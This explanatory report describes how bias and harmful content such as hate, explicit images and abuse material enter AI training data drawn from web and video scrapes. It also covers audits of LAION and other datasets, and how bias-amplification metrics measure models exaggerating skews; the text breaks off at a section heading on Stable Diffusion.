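# Bias and harmful content in models trained on unlabelled web and video data, and how well filters and rewards reduce them

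## How models learn from unlabelled web and video data

Large AI models that write text, recognise images or generate video learn most of what they know from material copied in bulk from the internet. Nearly all of this material is unlabelled, meaning that no person has attached answers or categories to it for training. It includes billions of pages, too many for people to mark which are true, which are cruel and which are advertisements.

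A model trained on unlabelled web and video data picks up grammar and facts, but it can also pick up social bias and harmful content. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model depicts, describes or treats groups of people, as when a video generator draws nearly every nurse as a woman. Harmful content is material that a stated policy rules out, such as hate, sexual abuse or graphic violence. Developers try to limit both by filtering the data (using rules or classifiers to remove items before training), changing the proportions of the data, and rewarding the model for some outputs over others.

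### The path of a web page

For many language models, training data starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected and given away archives of the web since 2008. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, obeys the file that site owners can use to tell crawlers to stay out. It also gives priority to addresses near the well-linked core of the web, so a little-known recipe on a small cooking site may never be collected.

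Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's staff for the Mozilla Foundation study *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* and concluded that Common Crawl's archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. English dominates the archive, and communities with few incoming links are less likely to appear. Some large sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves in hate speech because researchers need it for their studies. Even so, by Baack's count, at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

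A web crawler saves each page as raw code, including menus, cookie notices and adverts. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, rejects it because it contains leftover menu text, and extracts the main text from the raw records instead. Developers then filter the text by language, apply rules of thumb about quality, and remove duplicates, which can make up most of the data. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English dataset built from twelve years of crawls, in which deleting exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, or 22.4% of the original number. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only 5.5% of the remaining documents.

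Some of the pages that pass filtering are used more than others in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are public. The team sorted web text into 24 topics, trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on their tests. That mixture sharply increased the share of science and software. Within each topic, they also repeated pages that a quality classifier scored highly: in one worked example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The resulting text differs greatly from the raw distribution, which is the mix of content in scraped data before anyone selects or reweights it.

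Software splits the recipe into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "whisk the eggs with the", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process on more text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The penalty falls as the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the text, whatever those frequencies are.

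### The path of a video clip

Video needs more preparation, and developers use other models for much of it. NVIDIA's report *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes Cosmos-Predict2.5, a model that generates video for training robots and self-driving cars. Its developers started with more than 200 million videos, totalling about 35 million hours, from the open internet and private collections.

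NVIDIA's team first split each video at the cuts between shots. Software then cropped out black borders and discarded clips shorter than five seconds, which left 6 billion clips. A series of filters scored each clip for looks, amount of motion, overlaid text, distortion and editing artefacts. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, made the last check, which required the most computation. The team also excluded video games, animations and cartoons because the physics in them is wrong. About 4% of the clips survived filtering and the removal of near-duplicates, compared with 30% in the pipeline for the previous version.

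The coffee clip still has no description, so the developers cut it into five-second windows and used another company's model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write short, medium and long captions for each. The video model learns what words mean from those captions. If the captioning model habitually infers people's jobs from their clothes, the video model learns from those inferences too.

*LynnReal-Omni* (2026) reports a similarly large loss for a video generator built from public videos, with about 0.6% of the original storage remaining after processing. This figure measures storage, so it is not directly comparable with NVIDIA's, which is a share of clips.

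### Where the right answer comes from

All training compares a model's output with a target. Methods that don't use hand-made labels get this target from different sources, and the source determines whether the model's own mistakes can get back into its training.

In self-supervised learning the data supply the target. The next word of the recipe is one example. For video, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid patches of a clip and trained a model to predict what was missing. Their model does not predict pixels, since the exact position of every leaf on a tree is hopeless to guess. It predicts a numerical summary of the hidden part, by minimising

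‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here *y* is the full clip, *x* is the clip with patches removed, E is the encoder that turns video into summaries, P is the predictor, and Δ marks where the gaps are. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's recent weights. The target is therefore partly the model's own product, which makes V-JEPA 2 a less clear example of self-supervised learning than next-word prediction. It still qualifies because the target summarises real footage, and training does not treat the model's guesses about what the footage shows as correct.

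Weak supervision takes its target from captions or other information that came with the item. For example, if someone posts a photo with the words "our dog at the beach", a model can learn to match the photo to those words. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a self-supervised image model from Meta, traces the approach from early attempts to predict every word of a caption to CLIP, which learns image and caption summaries jointly. People wrote the captions, though not as training labels, and the model's own output isn't used to make the target.

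In self-training, a model's output becomes training data for that model or its successor. For example, a classifier learns from a thousand hand-labelled photos of birds, labels a million more, and those photos and labels are then used for further training. Labels that a model produces are called pseudo-labels when training treats them as correct, so a heron wrongly labelled a stork is used as an example of a stork. The captions in NVIDIA's pipeline are also pseudo-labels, but training on them is not self-training, because a different model wrote them.

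A self-evolving model also writes the questions. Given an unlabelled photo of a table, it might generate a question about how many cups there are, answer it eight times, and earn a reward for each answer that matches the most frequent one. In *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of models that handle both text and images, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the most frequent answer may still be wrong. They also found that the boundaries between "self-evolution", "self-training" and several similar terms are blurring, but they insist on distinguishing training that changes the model from a second attempt that only improves one answer.

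One model can be trained with all of these methods. Pretraining is the long first training run on a large amount of raw data. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's behaviour, for example by showing it good answers or rewarding it for giving them. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Machine-written text entered the training data well before post-training. The 47 days include a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, and roughly 57% of those tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic, most of which were written or rewritten by models.

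Training with rewards requires a way to score outputs. A reward model is trained to do this from human preferences, typically workers' rankings of several answers to the same prompt, and its scores then guide another model's training. A judge model is a general model instructed to grade outputs or data. The vision-language model at the end of NVIDIA's filter chain serves as a judge.

### How unfiltered is "unfiltered"?

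People often describe web-trained models as trained on unfiltered data, a description that can leave out a lot. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a sense of how much by applying standard filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages that predate 2023. The first three rows below each show one filter applied alone to the full sample, and the last two show complete filtering recipes.

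| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

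One developer's "web data" can be six times the size of another's, even when both come from the same crawl. None of the three single filters targets hate or abuse, yet the English filter alone discards more than two thirds of the text. The 2.1% figure probably overstates the share DCLM-Baseline keeps, because a small random sample contains fewer duplicates to delete. For the full archive, its developers estimate a share closer to 1%.

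Even the untouched sample had been shaped by the crawler's priorities and a text extractor. Image collections can go through more selection than this. The pool behind DINOv3 came from about 17 billion Instagram images, which Siméoni and colleagues report had already been through the platform's moderation. Such data count as unfiltered only if the term ignores filtering done before the researchers collected them.

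Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering web data improves the models trained on it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough passes over the data. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever overtaking most of them. Extrapolating to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they expect unfiltered data to overtake RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset, at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about two thousand times the largest training run they cite. They measured how well the models predicted clean English text and ran some standard question-answering tests. The result gives developers who can train at very large scale a reason to drop quality filters, but the study did not measure how doing so would affect bias or harmful output.

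### The people behind unlabelled data

In *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, Lao (2026) argues that human judgement still shapes models trained on unlabelled images, because people choose what to photograph, post and collect, and they also design the training objective. To illustrate this, Lao searched Google Images for "tiger" and "cup". The tigers appeared in the middle of the frame in standard poses, and most of the cups had their handles on the right.

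Two searches are weak evidence, and the search engine's ranking already affects which results appear. The argument about how training works is stronger. Many self-supervised methods take two altered versions of one photo, often two different crops, and train the model to represent them similarly. If the photographer centred a cup, both crops probably contain it, and the model learns something like a concept of cups. This works because the photographer had already chosen the photo's subject. In a photo of a street market, one crop might show a bus and the other a fruit stall, but the same objective pushes the model to treat them as one thing.

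Lao supports the claim that the learning objective breaks down without a photographer's framing with scores for DINOv3's predecessors in the DINO family. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a picture, rose when developers added object-centred photos and fell when the extra images were more generic. But ImageNet itself consists largely of object-centred photos, so accuracy may have fallen simply because generic training data resembles the test less. Framing would still matter in that case, but the drop wouldn't show that the learning objective breaks down without it.

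To train V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues took 1.4 million hours of barely filtered YouTube video and kept the scenes that most resembled four existing datasets, which researchers had built to train or test models that recognise human actions. Average accuracy over six tests was 1.4 points higher than with uncurated video. Three of the six tests came from those same datasets, though the team kept the test videos themselves out of the pool. The model trained without labels, but lists of categories that people had drawn up still determined which videos it trained on.

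One objection is that every learning system depends on human choices, including the design of the camera, which would make the point true but trivial. Lao replies that if assumptions are unavoidable, researchers should say which ones they rely on. Lao also grants that some useful structure depends little on human taste, such as the way objects move separately from their backgrounds and geometry constrains depth. The word "supervision" can also fairly be questioned, since it normally means a target for each example. A photographer's framing changes which examples exist but doesn't provide targets for them, so "selection" would be more precise.

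Unlabelled data, such as a photo of a centred cup, is not necessarily neutral. If people photograph and post some groups mainly in certain roles, that skew enters the data in the same way as the pattern in cup handles. It can then spread through pretrained models to many systems whose builders never handled the pictures. Lao checked 287 computer-vision papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in their titles and found that a growing share built on models that others had already pretrained, mostly from a handful of families such as DINO and CLIP.

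## What biases and harmful content the raw data contain

Critics of web data often conflate four problems. A dataset can contain illegal material, especially images of child sexual abuse. It can contain hateful or explicit material that is legal in many places but may violate a developer's policy. It can contain skewed associations, such as showing women mostly in sexual contexts and men as executives. It can also nearly omit a group or show it mainly as a caricature.

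The difference matters because a data filter judges one item at a time, so it can act only on what a single item contains.

| Problem | Can one item reveal it? | What removing items can do |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal material | Yes, though often only by comparison with a list of known files | Take it out |
| Hateful or explicit material | Usually, once a policy defines it | Take out much of it, with some mistakes |
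| Skewed associations | No | Shift the proportions, by dropping items that are harmless on their own |
| Absence of a group | No | Nothing, or make it worse |
| Caricature of a group | Sometimes | Take out the fakes, leaving even less about the group |

Bias and explicit content also overlap. A pornographic photo captioned "Latina" is explicit, and it also adds to an association between the word and pornography. A filter for explicit images has a fair chance of catching any one such photo, but the association can survive filtering. If 28 of every 100 photos with that caption are sexual, a filter that catches half of them leaves 14 among 86, so about one in six of the remaining photos is still sexual.

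### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented case of illegal material is in LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images and their accompanying text. The nonprofit LAION built the list from Common Crawl's archive and ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing it. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel's team at Stanford searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most US institutions cannot legally view such images, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, so researchers compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known CSAM. The team used cryptographic fingerprints, which match only identical files, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can also find similar pictures. It also ran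 classifiers and searched for images resembling known CSAM, which produced new candidates for outside organisations to check.

The search found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outsiders confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. The team had checked more than 32 million entries, a little over half a percent of the dataset, and thought its count was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

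LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset's fingerprints with 16.2 million supplied by two child-protection organisations and with a list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, and says it refutes claims that the true number is many thousands.

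The "undercount" and the "upper bound" are compatible, because LAION's bound covers only material that its partners had catalogued by July 2024. Such catalogues may miss a lot. By LAION's own totals, the two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from the much shorter list that Thiel supplied.

Even 2,236 links are only 0.000038% of the dataset, so a spot check of a million random entries would most likely find none. A link in the dataset also doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the image. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered LAION's data before training on it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

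### Hateful and explicit captions

Hate and pornography are far more common, but how common depends on where the auditor draws the line.

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 414 million images with their alt text, the description that a website attaches to an image for people who use screen readers. LAION had already used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to discard poorly matched pairs, so the data were not quite raw.

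The team first typed ordinary words into the dataset's search page. "Big", "small", "Aunty" and "Mummy" all brought up images from pornographic sites, and some results depicted rape. But the search page ran on CLIP, which might have caused these results. So the team searched the captions directly, selected every caption containing a chosen word, and counted how many had at least one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" and "hot", in the caption or web address.

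| Word in caption | Captions found | Share with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These shares come from a crude list of seven words. "Hot" also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel", so if the search matched parts of words, the shares are too high. LAION's automatic label for explicit images marked far fewer entries, only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" entries that the word list caught. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the label was unreliable. Some of the gap could equally come from harmless entries that the word list caught, but the search page makes it hard to believe that 164 was the right number.

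Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then asked what happens to hateful text as a dataset grows. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion pairs. They drew 16 million captions from the two sets and ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source program that scores text for hate, for aggression, and for whether it targets particular people. Their measure is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold, here 0.5:

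rate = 100 × (captions scoring above 0.5) ÷ (captions sampled)

The share of captions flagged as hateful was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger, or about 3.0 and 3.4 per thousand, and the margins of error don't overlap. The paper reports a relative rise of nearly 12%, a cautious figure because it compares the top of the first margin with the bottom of the second. Because the larger set has many more captions, the number flagged rose from 1.2 million to roughly 8 million.

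It is less clear whether size caused the increase. LAION loosened its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger set, and the team also suspects that this set drew more on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl. A larger dataset with the original threshold and sources of similar quality might have shown no increase.

The result also depends on how one classifier scores hate. One of the paper's sample captions, a political headline complaining that government spending will go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.90, though many content policies would allow it.

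LAION's filter for explicit content scores only the image. Birhane and colleagues found a weak correlation between its scores and hateful text (0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some inoffensive pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women. To catch such pairs, a filter would also have to score the caption.

### Who appears next to which words

A skew is visible only across many images, so an auditor has to count people across the dataset and compare the counts with a baseline. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched LAION-400M for "CEO", "school girl" and "terrorist" and judged that the results repeated sexist and Eurocentric stereotypes, but they gave no counts.

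*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in the dataset's images. The team used software to draw a box around each person it detected, then discarded boxes too small to judge, leaving about 200 million. Three vision-language models labelled the people in a sample of these boxes. The team trained a classifier on the labels on which the models agreed, then ran it on every box. The resulting pseudo-labels are predictions based on appearance and may differ from how people would describe themselves.

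About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people appeared in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier gave no ethnicity for more than half of the boxes.

Next, the team took every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and worked out how far each group's share differed from normal:

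Δ = (group's share among images with crime words) ÷ (group's share in the whole dataset) − 1

A Δ of 0 means no association, and a Δ of 1 means that the group's share doubles.

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

When a caption contains a word related to crime, the person in the picture may be a victim, a lawyer or an actor rather than a suspect. A model that learns from which words and faces occur together is still likely to associate that person's face with crime.

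The ethnicity figures are less reliable than the gender ones. Two people checked 648 of the labels, and their agreement with the classifier on ethnicity scored 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.65. "Middle Eastern" was among the categories they disputed most, and it has the largest figure in the table. Girrbach and colleagues also found that the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If it infers ethnicity from the setting too, it could label someone in a news photo from a war zone as Middle Eastern because of the rubble. That could inflate the 206%, though only a very large error could account for all of it.

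The data are also skewed in subjects that no filter for harmful content would remove. The team had a model describe each person and looked for the topics most over-represented in each group's descriptions. These included ice hockey and management for white men, beauty pageants and pregnancy for white women, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food for Southeast Asians. Some of this skew may come from the model that wrote the descriptions. Even so, a photo of a market stall is unobjectionable, so a developer who wanted to weaken the association between Southeast Asians and markets would have to delete good photos or find different ones.

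LAION's data remain in use. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a new open collection for training image generators. Of its 103.8 million images, 46.3 million come from LAION-2B-en. They kept only LAION images that were also in the safer Re-LAION release, then removed any image flagged by at least one of three further classifiers. These steps target explicit images but can't correct a skew spread across millions of harmless ones.

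### African American Language in text

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many, but not all, African Americans speak. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language text is in 12 open collections for training language models, and how much of that text is of good quality.

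A classifier picked out documents in which African American Language was the most likely variety of English. Among the general collections, their share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in a sample of the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, which is restricted to educational pages, it was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. These figures are far below what one would expect from the US population, although nobody knows what the right share would be, since English-language websites come from all over the world.

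The classifier's counts could be too high or too low. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample from C4, a widely used extract of Common Crawl. They found features of the language in 45% of the texts where the classifier was only moderately confident, but in just 23% of those where it was most confident, because many of those were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So the true amount may be less than half of what the classifier counted. But the classifier would also have missed the language where it appeared only in a few lines of dialogue in a long page of standard English.

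The C4 texts that did contain features of African American Language were also of poor quality. The readers thought 51% of them were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and others were forum posts that exaggerated the style or company social media posts that used it to sell things. The readers may have been somewhat too suspicious, since annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of texts written by people to be unnatural or machine-made, but 51% is much higher than that.

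The three annotators, who shared a first language and had similar training, also rated 28.9% of the texts as inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These two figures deserve less weight because the annotators agreed less on them. Agreement on whether a text came from a native speaker was decent, with a kappa of 0.62, but kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, which is no better than chance. This suggests that an automatic filter may also struggle to identify stereotypes reliably.

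About 12% of the texts that the classifier picked out of C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The lyrics are authentic, and they misrepresent the language only because they make up so much of a tiny sample, while everyday conversation, which rarely gets written down online, is missing. Removing the lyrics would leave a model with even less to learn from, and most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested already favour standard English.

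### Why so little is known about video

Few published audits examine the large scraped video collections. WebVid (10.7 million stock clips), HowTo100M (cut from 1.2 million YouTube videos) and Panda-70M (about 71 million clips) appear to have received far less scrutiny than LAION's images. The available information comes mostly from the makers' own accounts of their precautions. For instance, *Panda-70M* (2024) mentions an internal automatic filter for violent or hateful language and for text about drugs, but the filter as described checks text, so it could miss harmful images.

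Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-BVD*, present a much larger collection of 80 million videos, 97% of them from YouTube. They added no safety filter, reasoning that the platforms already moderate uploads, and they acknowledge that the videos may contain stereotypes and uneven representation. Relying on moderation is risky even for illegal content. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that some of the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media sites. Moderators also judge uploads individually, so they have no reason to reject a video because the collection as a whole is skewed.

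The broadest study of video datasets, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced the origins of 104 public datasets and found that YouTube had become by far the largest source, with nearly a million hours. The study recorded licences and the countries where the datasets' makers work, but didn't examine who or what the clips show.

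Two small checks of YouTube videos found a skew towards men. *It's Time for Artistic Correspondence in Music and Video* (2022) reports that a face classifier found mostly men's faces in 1,368 music videos and mostly women's in 711. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test set of English-language videos, leans towards men and people over 40. Neither set is a random sample of YouTube, and results from music videos can't be assumed to hold for cookery lessons or news.

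Video is harder to audit, partly because there is so much of it. LAION-BVD contains 13.5 million hours, which would take one person about 1,500 years to watch nonstop. Videos also disappear. When the team tried to download 130 million of them, about 40% of the links failed, so an auditor who starts a year later will study a different collection than the model trained on.

Searching the captions was an easy way to find harmful content in LAION's images, but it works poorly for video. In LAION-BVD, a small model wrote the captions from at most 32 frames per video, with instructions to use no more than 20 words, so a slur spoken in the ninth minute won't appear in them. An auditor would need to transcribe the sound as well as inspect the frames, and some content is harmful only when the two are combined.

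People are also hard to count, because the same face may appear in hundreds of frames. The figures in *SONIC-O1* count a speaker again each time that person appears in another test segment. Classifiers add further errors. The one used on the music videos identified gender correctly in 93% of its test photos but race in only 72%, which is too inaccurate to measure a modest racial skew.

### Closed datasets and disclosure rules

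Outsiders can't run any of these audits on the leading developers' datasets. Some companies do their own checks, and Amazon has scanned web data for abuse images, but the data stay private. The Stanford team scanned only LAION, as Fortune (2023) noted. The fact that the best-known scandals concern an open dataset is therefore only weak evidence that closed ones are cleaner.

Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain private, copyrighted or synthetic material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary"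 of the training content. xAI challenged the California law, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets. The company lost in March and is appealing.

The disclosures so far contain little detail. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. It doesn't show how many of the web pages were hateful, what the captions with "Latina" looked like, or whether any African American Language survived the filtering. Orr points out that the disclosures give no way to compare how datasets affect different populations.

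Orr doubts that finer detail would solve the problem, because a list of contents doesn't explain why developers made their choices. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and nobody outside the companies knows how these decide which pages to fetch first. Such explanations matter for holding companies to account, but a list of contents still helps a lot in finding bias and abuse. Thiel found the abuse images through LAION's list of links, without needing to know the reasons for LAION's choices.

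Researchers who can't see the training data have to guess at it from what models produce. *VABench* (2025), a set of tests for video generators, reports that Google's Veo 3 mostly generates people who look white, while Seedance, from a Chinese developer, tends towards people who look Asian. It suggests that each company's private data lean towards its own region. This is plausible, but the observation comes from looking through samples by hand, without counts, and later training or prompt wording could produce the same pattern. The explanation also assumes that a model's output mirrors its data, but models can exaggerate a skew.

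## When a model reproduces a bias and when it exaggerates it

A model reproduces a bias when its output is as skewed as its training data, amplifies it when the output is more skewed, and dampens it when the output is less skewed. For example, if women are two thirds of the cooks in a set of training photos, a model that shows women as two thirds of cooks reproduces the bias, and one that shows them as five sixths amplifies it.

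Distinguishing reproduced bias from amplified bias helps to find the cause. If a model only reproduces a skew in its data, the data are the obvious place to fix it. Better data may not be enough if the model amplifies the skew, because something in its training or use is adding to it. A model that amplifies nothing can still be unfair, since it is as skewed as its data.

### How to measure amplification

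The first measure came from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They used imSitu, a collection of web photos in which people had labelled the activity and who was doing it. For each activity they worked out each gender's share:

b(cooking, woman) = cooking photos with a woman ÷ cooking photos with a woman or a man

This share was about 0.66 in the training photos and 0.84 in the trained model's labels for new photos, an amplification of 0.18. To get an overall score, Zhao and colleagues averaged the change across every pairing of an activity with a gender whose share in the training data was above one half. The average was 0.050, rising to 0.072 for activities that were already heavily skewed. For example, men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training photos and all of them in the model's labels. But even in this study, which made the idea popular,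 only about 46% of activities showed any amplification.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. It counts only positive associations, so it can miss a model that exaggerates how rarely some group does something. It doesn't account for how common each group is in the data. It also doesn't distinguish between a model guessing the activity from the person's gender and one guessing the gender from the activity.

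The second fault is the easiest to see with numbers. This is one of their cases, with men, women and cooking standing in for their abstract groups and task:

| Group | Photos | Really cooking | Model's label is "cooking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Women | 30 | 20 | 30 |

In the data, two thirds of the women and one third of the men are cooking. The model gets everyone's gender right but labels all the women as cooking and none of the men, so it exaggerates a real difference as much as possible.

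On the 2017 measure, cooking counts as skewed towards men because they appear in 30 of the 50 cooking photos, a share of 0.6, which is above one half. Their share in the model's labels is 0 of 30, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias. The score has the wrong sign because men make up three quarters of the people in the photos and would be the majority in almost any activity.

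The directional measure starts by asking whether a group and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. It then computes one of two differences:

- From group to label: Δ = P(model gives the label | group) − P(label is true | group)
- From label to group: Δ = P(model gives the group | label) − P(group is true | label)

The measure adds Δ where the group and label are positively associated in the data, subtracts it where they are not, and averages the results. In the example, women are positively associated with cooking, and their Δ is 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. Men are negatively associated with it, and their Δ is 0 − ⅓ = −⅓, which becomes +⅓ when subtracted. The average is ⅓, which indicates strong amplification from gender to activity. From activity to gender, the score is zero because the model made no mistakes about gender.

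The same problems appear in real data. MS-COCO, a standard set of photos with labelled objects, has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven photos, so the older measure counts ovens as associated with men, even though men are less common in those photos than in the dataset as a whole. For keyboards, the men's share rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's labels. Wang and Russakovsky found that this rise came from the model over-reporting men in photos with keyboards. The model under-reported keyboards in photos of men, so a developer who tried to fix the object detector would have been working on the wrong part.

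They also noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. Raising the cutoff for "man" until the two matched lowered the older score from 0.040 to 0.001, while the remedy Zhao's team designed lowered it only to 0.021. Some of the drop to 0.001 comes from the measure itself. Because the photos contain so many men, the older measure treats most objects as male, so any model that predicts fewer men will score better. Still, a little-examined default cutoff of 0.5 seems to have produced a good part of the reported amplification.

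The directional measure can also miss bias when a dataset is perfectly balanced. No group is then positively associated with any label, so if a model over-reports cooking for women and under-reports it equally for men, the two errors cancel and the score is zero. *DPA* (2024) offers a replacement for that case. For image captions, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes another directional measure, because scores from an older one can change with the software used to compare sentences.

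Whether a model appears to amplify or dampen a bias can depend on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences linking jobs to pronouns. The blanks have no correct answers, so they compared the same outputs with several baselines. Positive scores mean amplification and negative scores mean dampening. When the model guessed pronouns from jobs, it scored +0.137 against an equal split of "he" and "she", +0.037 against English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US workforce statistics. Only Wikipedia was part of the training data, so only that comparison measures amplification in the strict sense, and its score is just slightly larger than its margin of error (0.031).

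### Why training to match the data can overshoot

Next-word training rewards a model for giving each outcome the probability it has in the data. One reason the model can still exaggerate a bias is that it may have to choose a single answer. Suppose a photo shows a person at a stove, too blurred for anyone to make out their gender, and the model correctly estimates a two-thirds chance that the person is a woman. If it must choose, the most accurate answer is "woman". It will give that answer for every such photo, turning a 67% skew into a 100% skew. Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier that aims only for accuracy can end up always choosing the majority label.

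A model that draws its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, avoids this exaggeration. Many text generators work that way, but developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely without any change to the training. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and a probability of two thirds becomes four fifths.

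Another reason is that models learn easy cues first. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this with an artificial bias whose strength they could set. They sorted small photos of objects into two arbitrary classes and inverted some of them, so that "inverted" and "not inverted" stood in for social groups. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the photos in one class and 80% in the other. The networks had to name each photo's class, and the team scored them with the directional measure.

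Early in training, the networks amplified the bias heavily. Inversion is easy to spot and predicts the right class 80% of the time, so relying on it was the quickest way to cut errors. Amplification shrank as the networks learned to recognise the objects themselves, then rose slightly at the end. When the team swapped the roles, so that the networks had to identify inversion and the object served as the group, the networks dampened the bias early in training. In another experiment, the team blended a photo showing the class with one showing the group and varied which was more visible. Bias shrank when the group was hard to make out and grew when it was clearer than the class.

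The networks with the least and the most capacity amplified bias more than those in between. More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was past a certain size. The networks did not amplify bias when the data had none. On the simplest images, they also did not amplify it when the bias was total, because it could not increase any further.

These experiments used two classes of images about 30 pixels wide, so the exact curves may not carry over to large models. But the condition that Hall and colleagues identified is common. For example, it is often easier to tell from a photo that someone is a woman than that she is a surgeon. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that gaps in accuracy can widen even without a misleading association in the data, because some classes are harder for networks to learn than others. Balancing the labels would not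 close such gaps.

### The paradox study of Stable Diffusion

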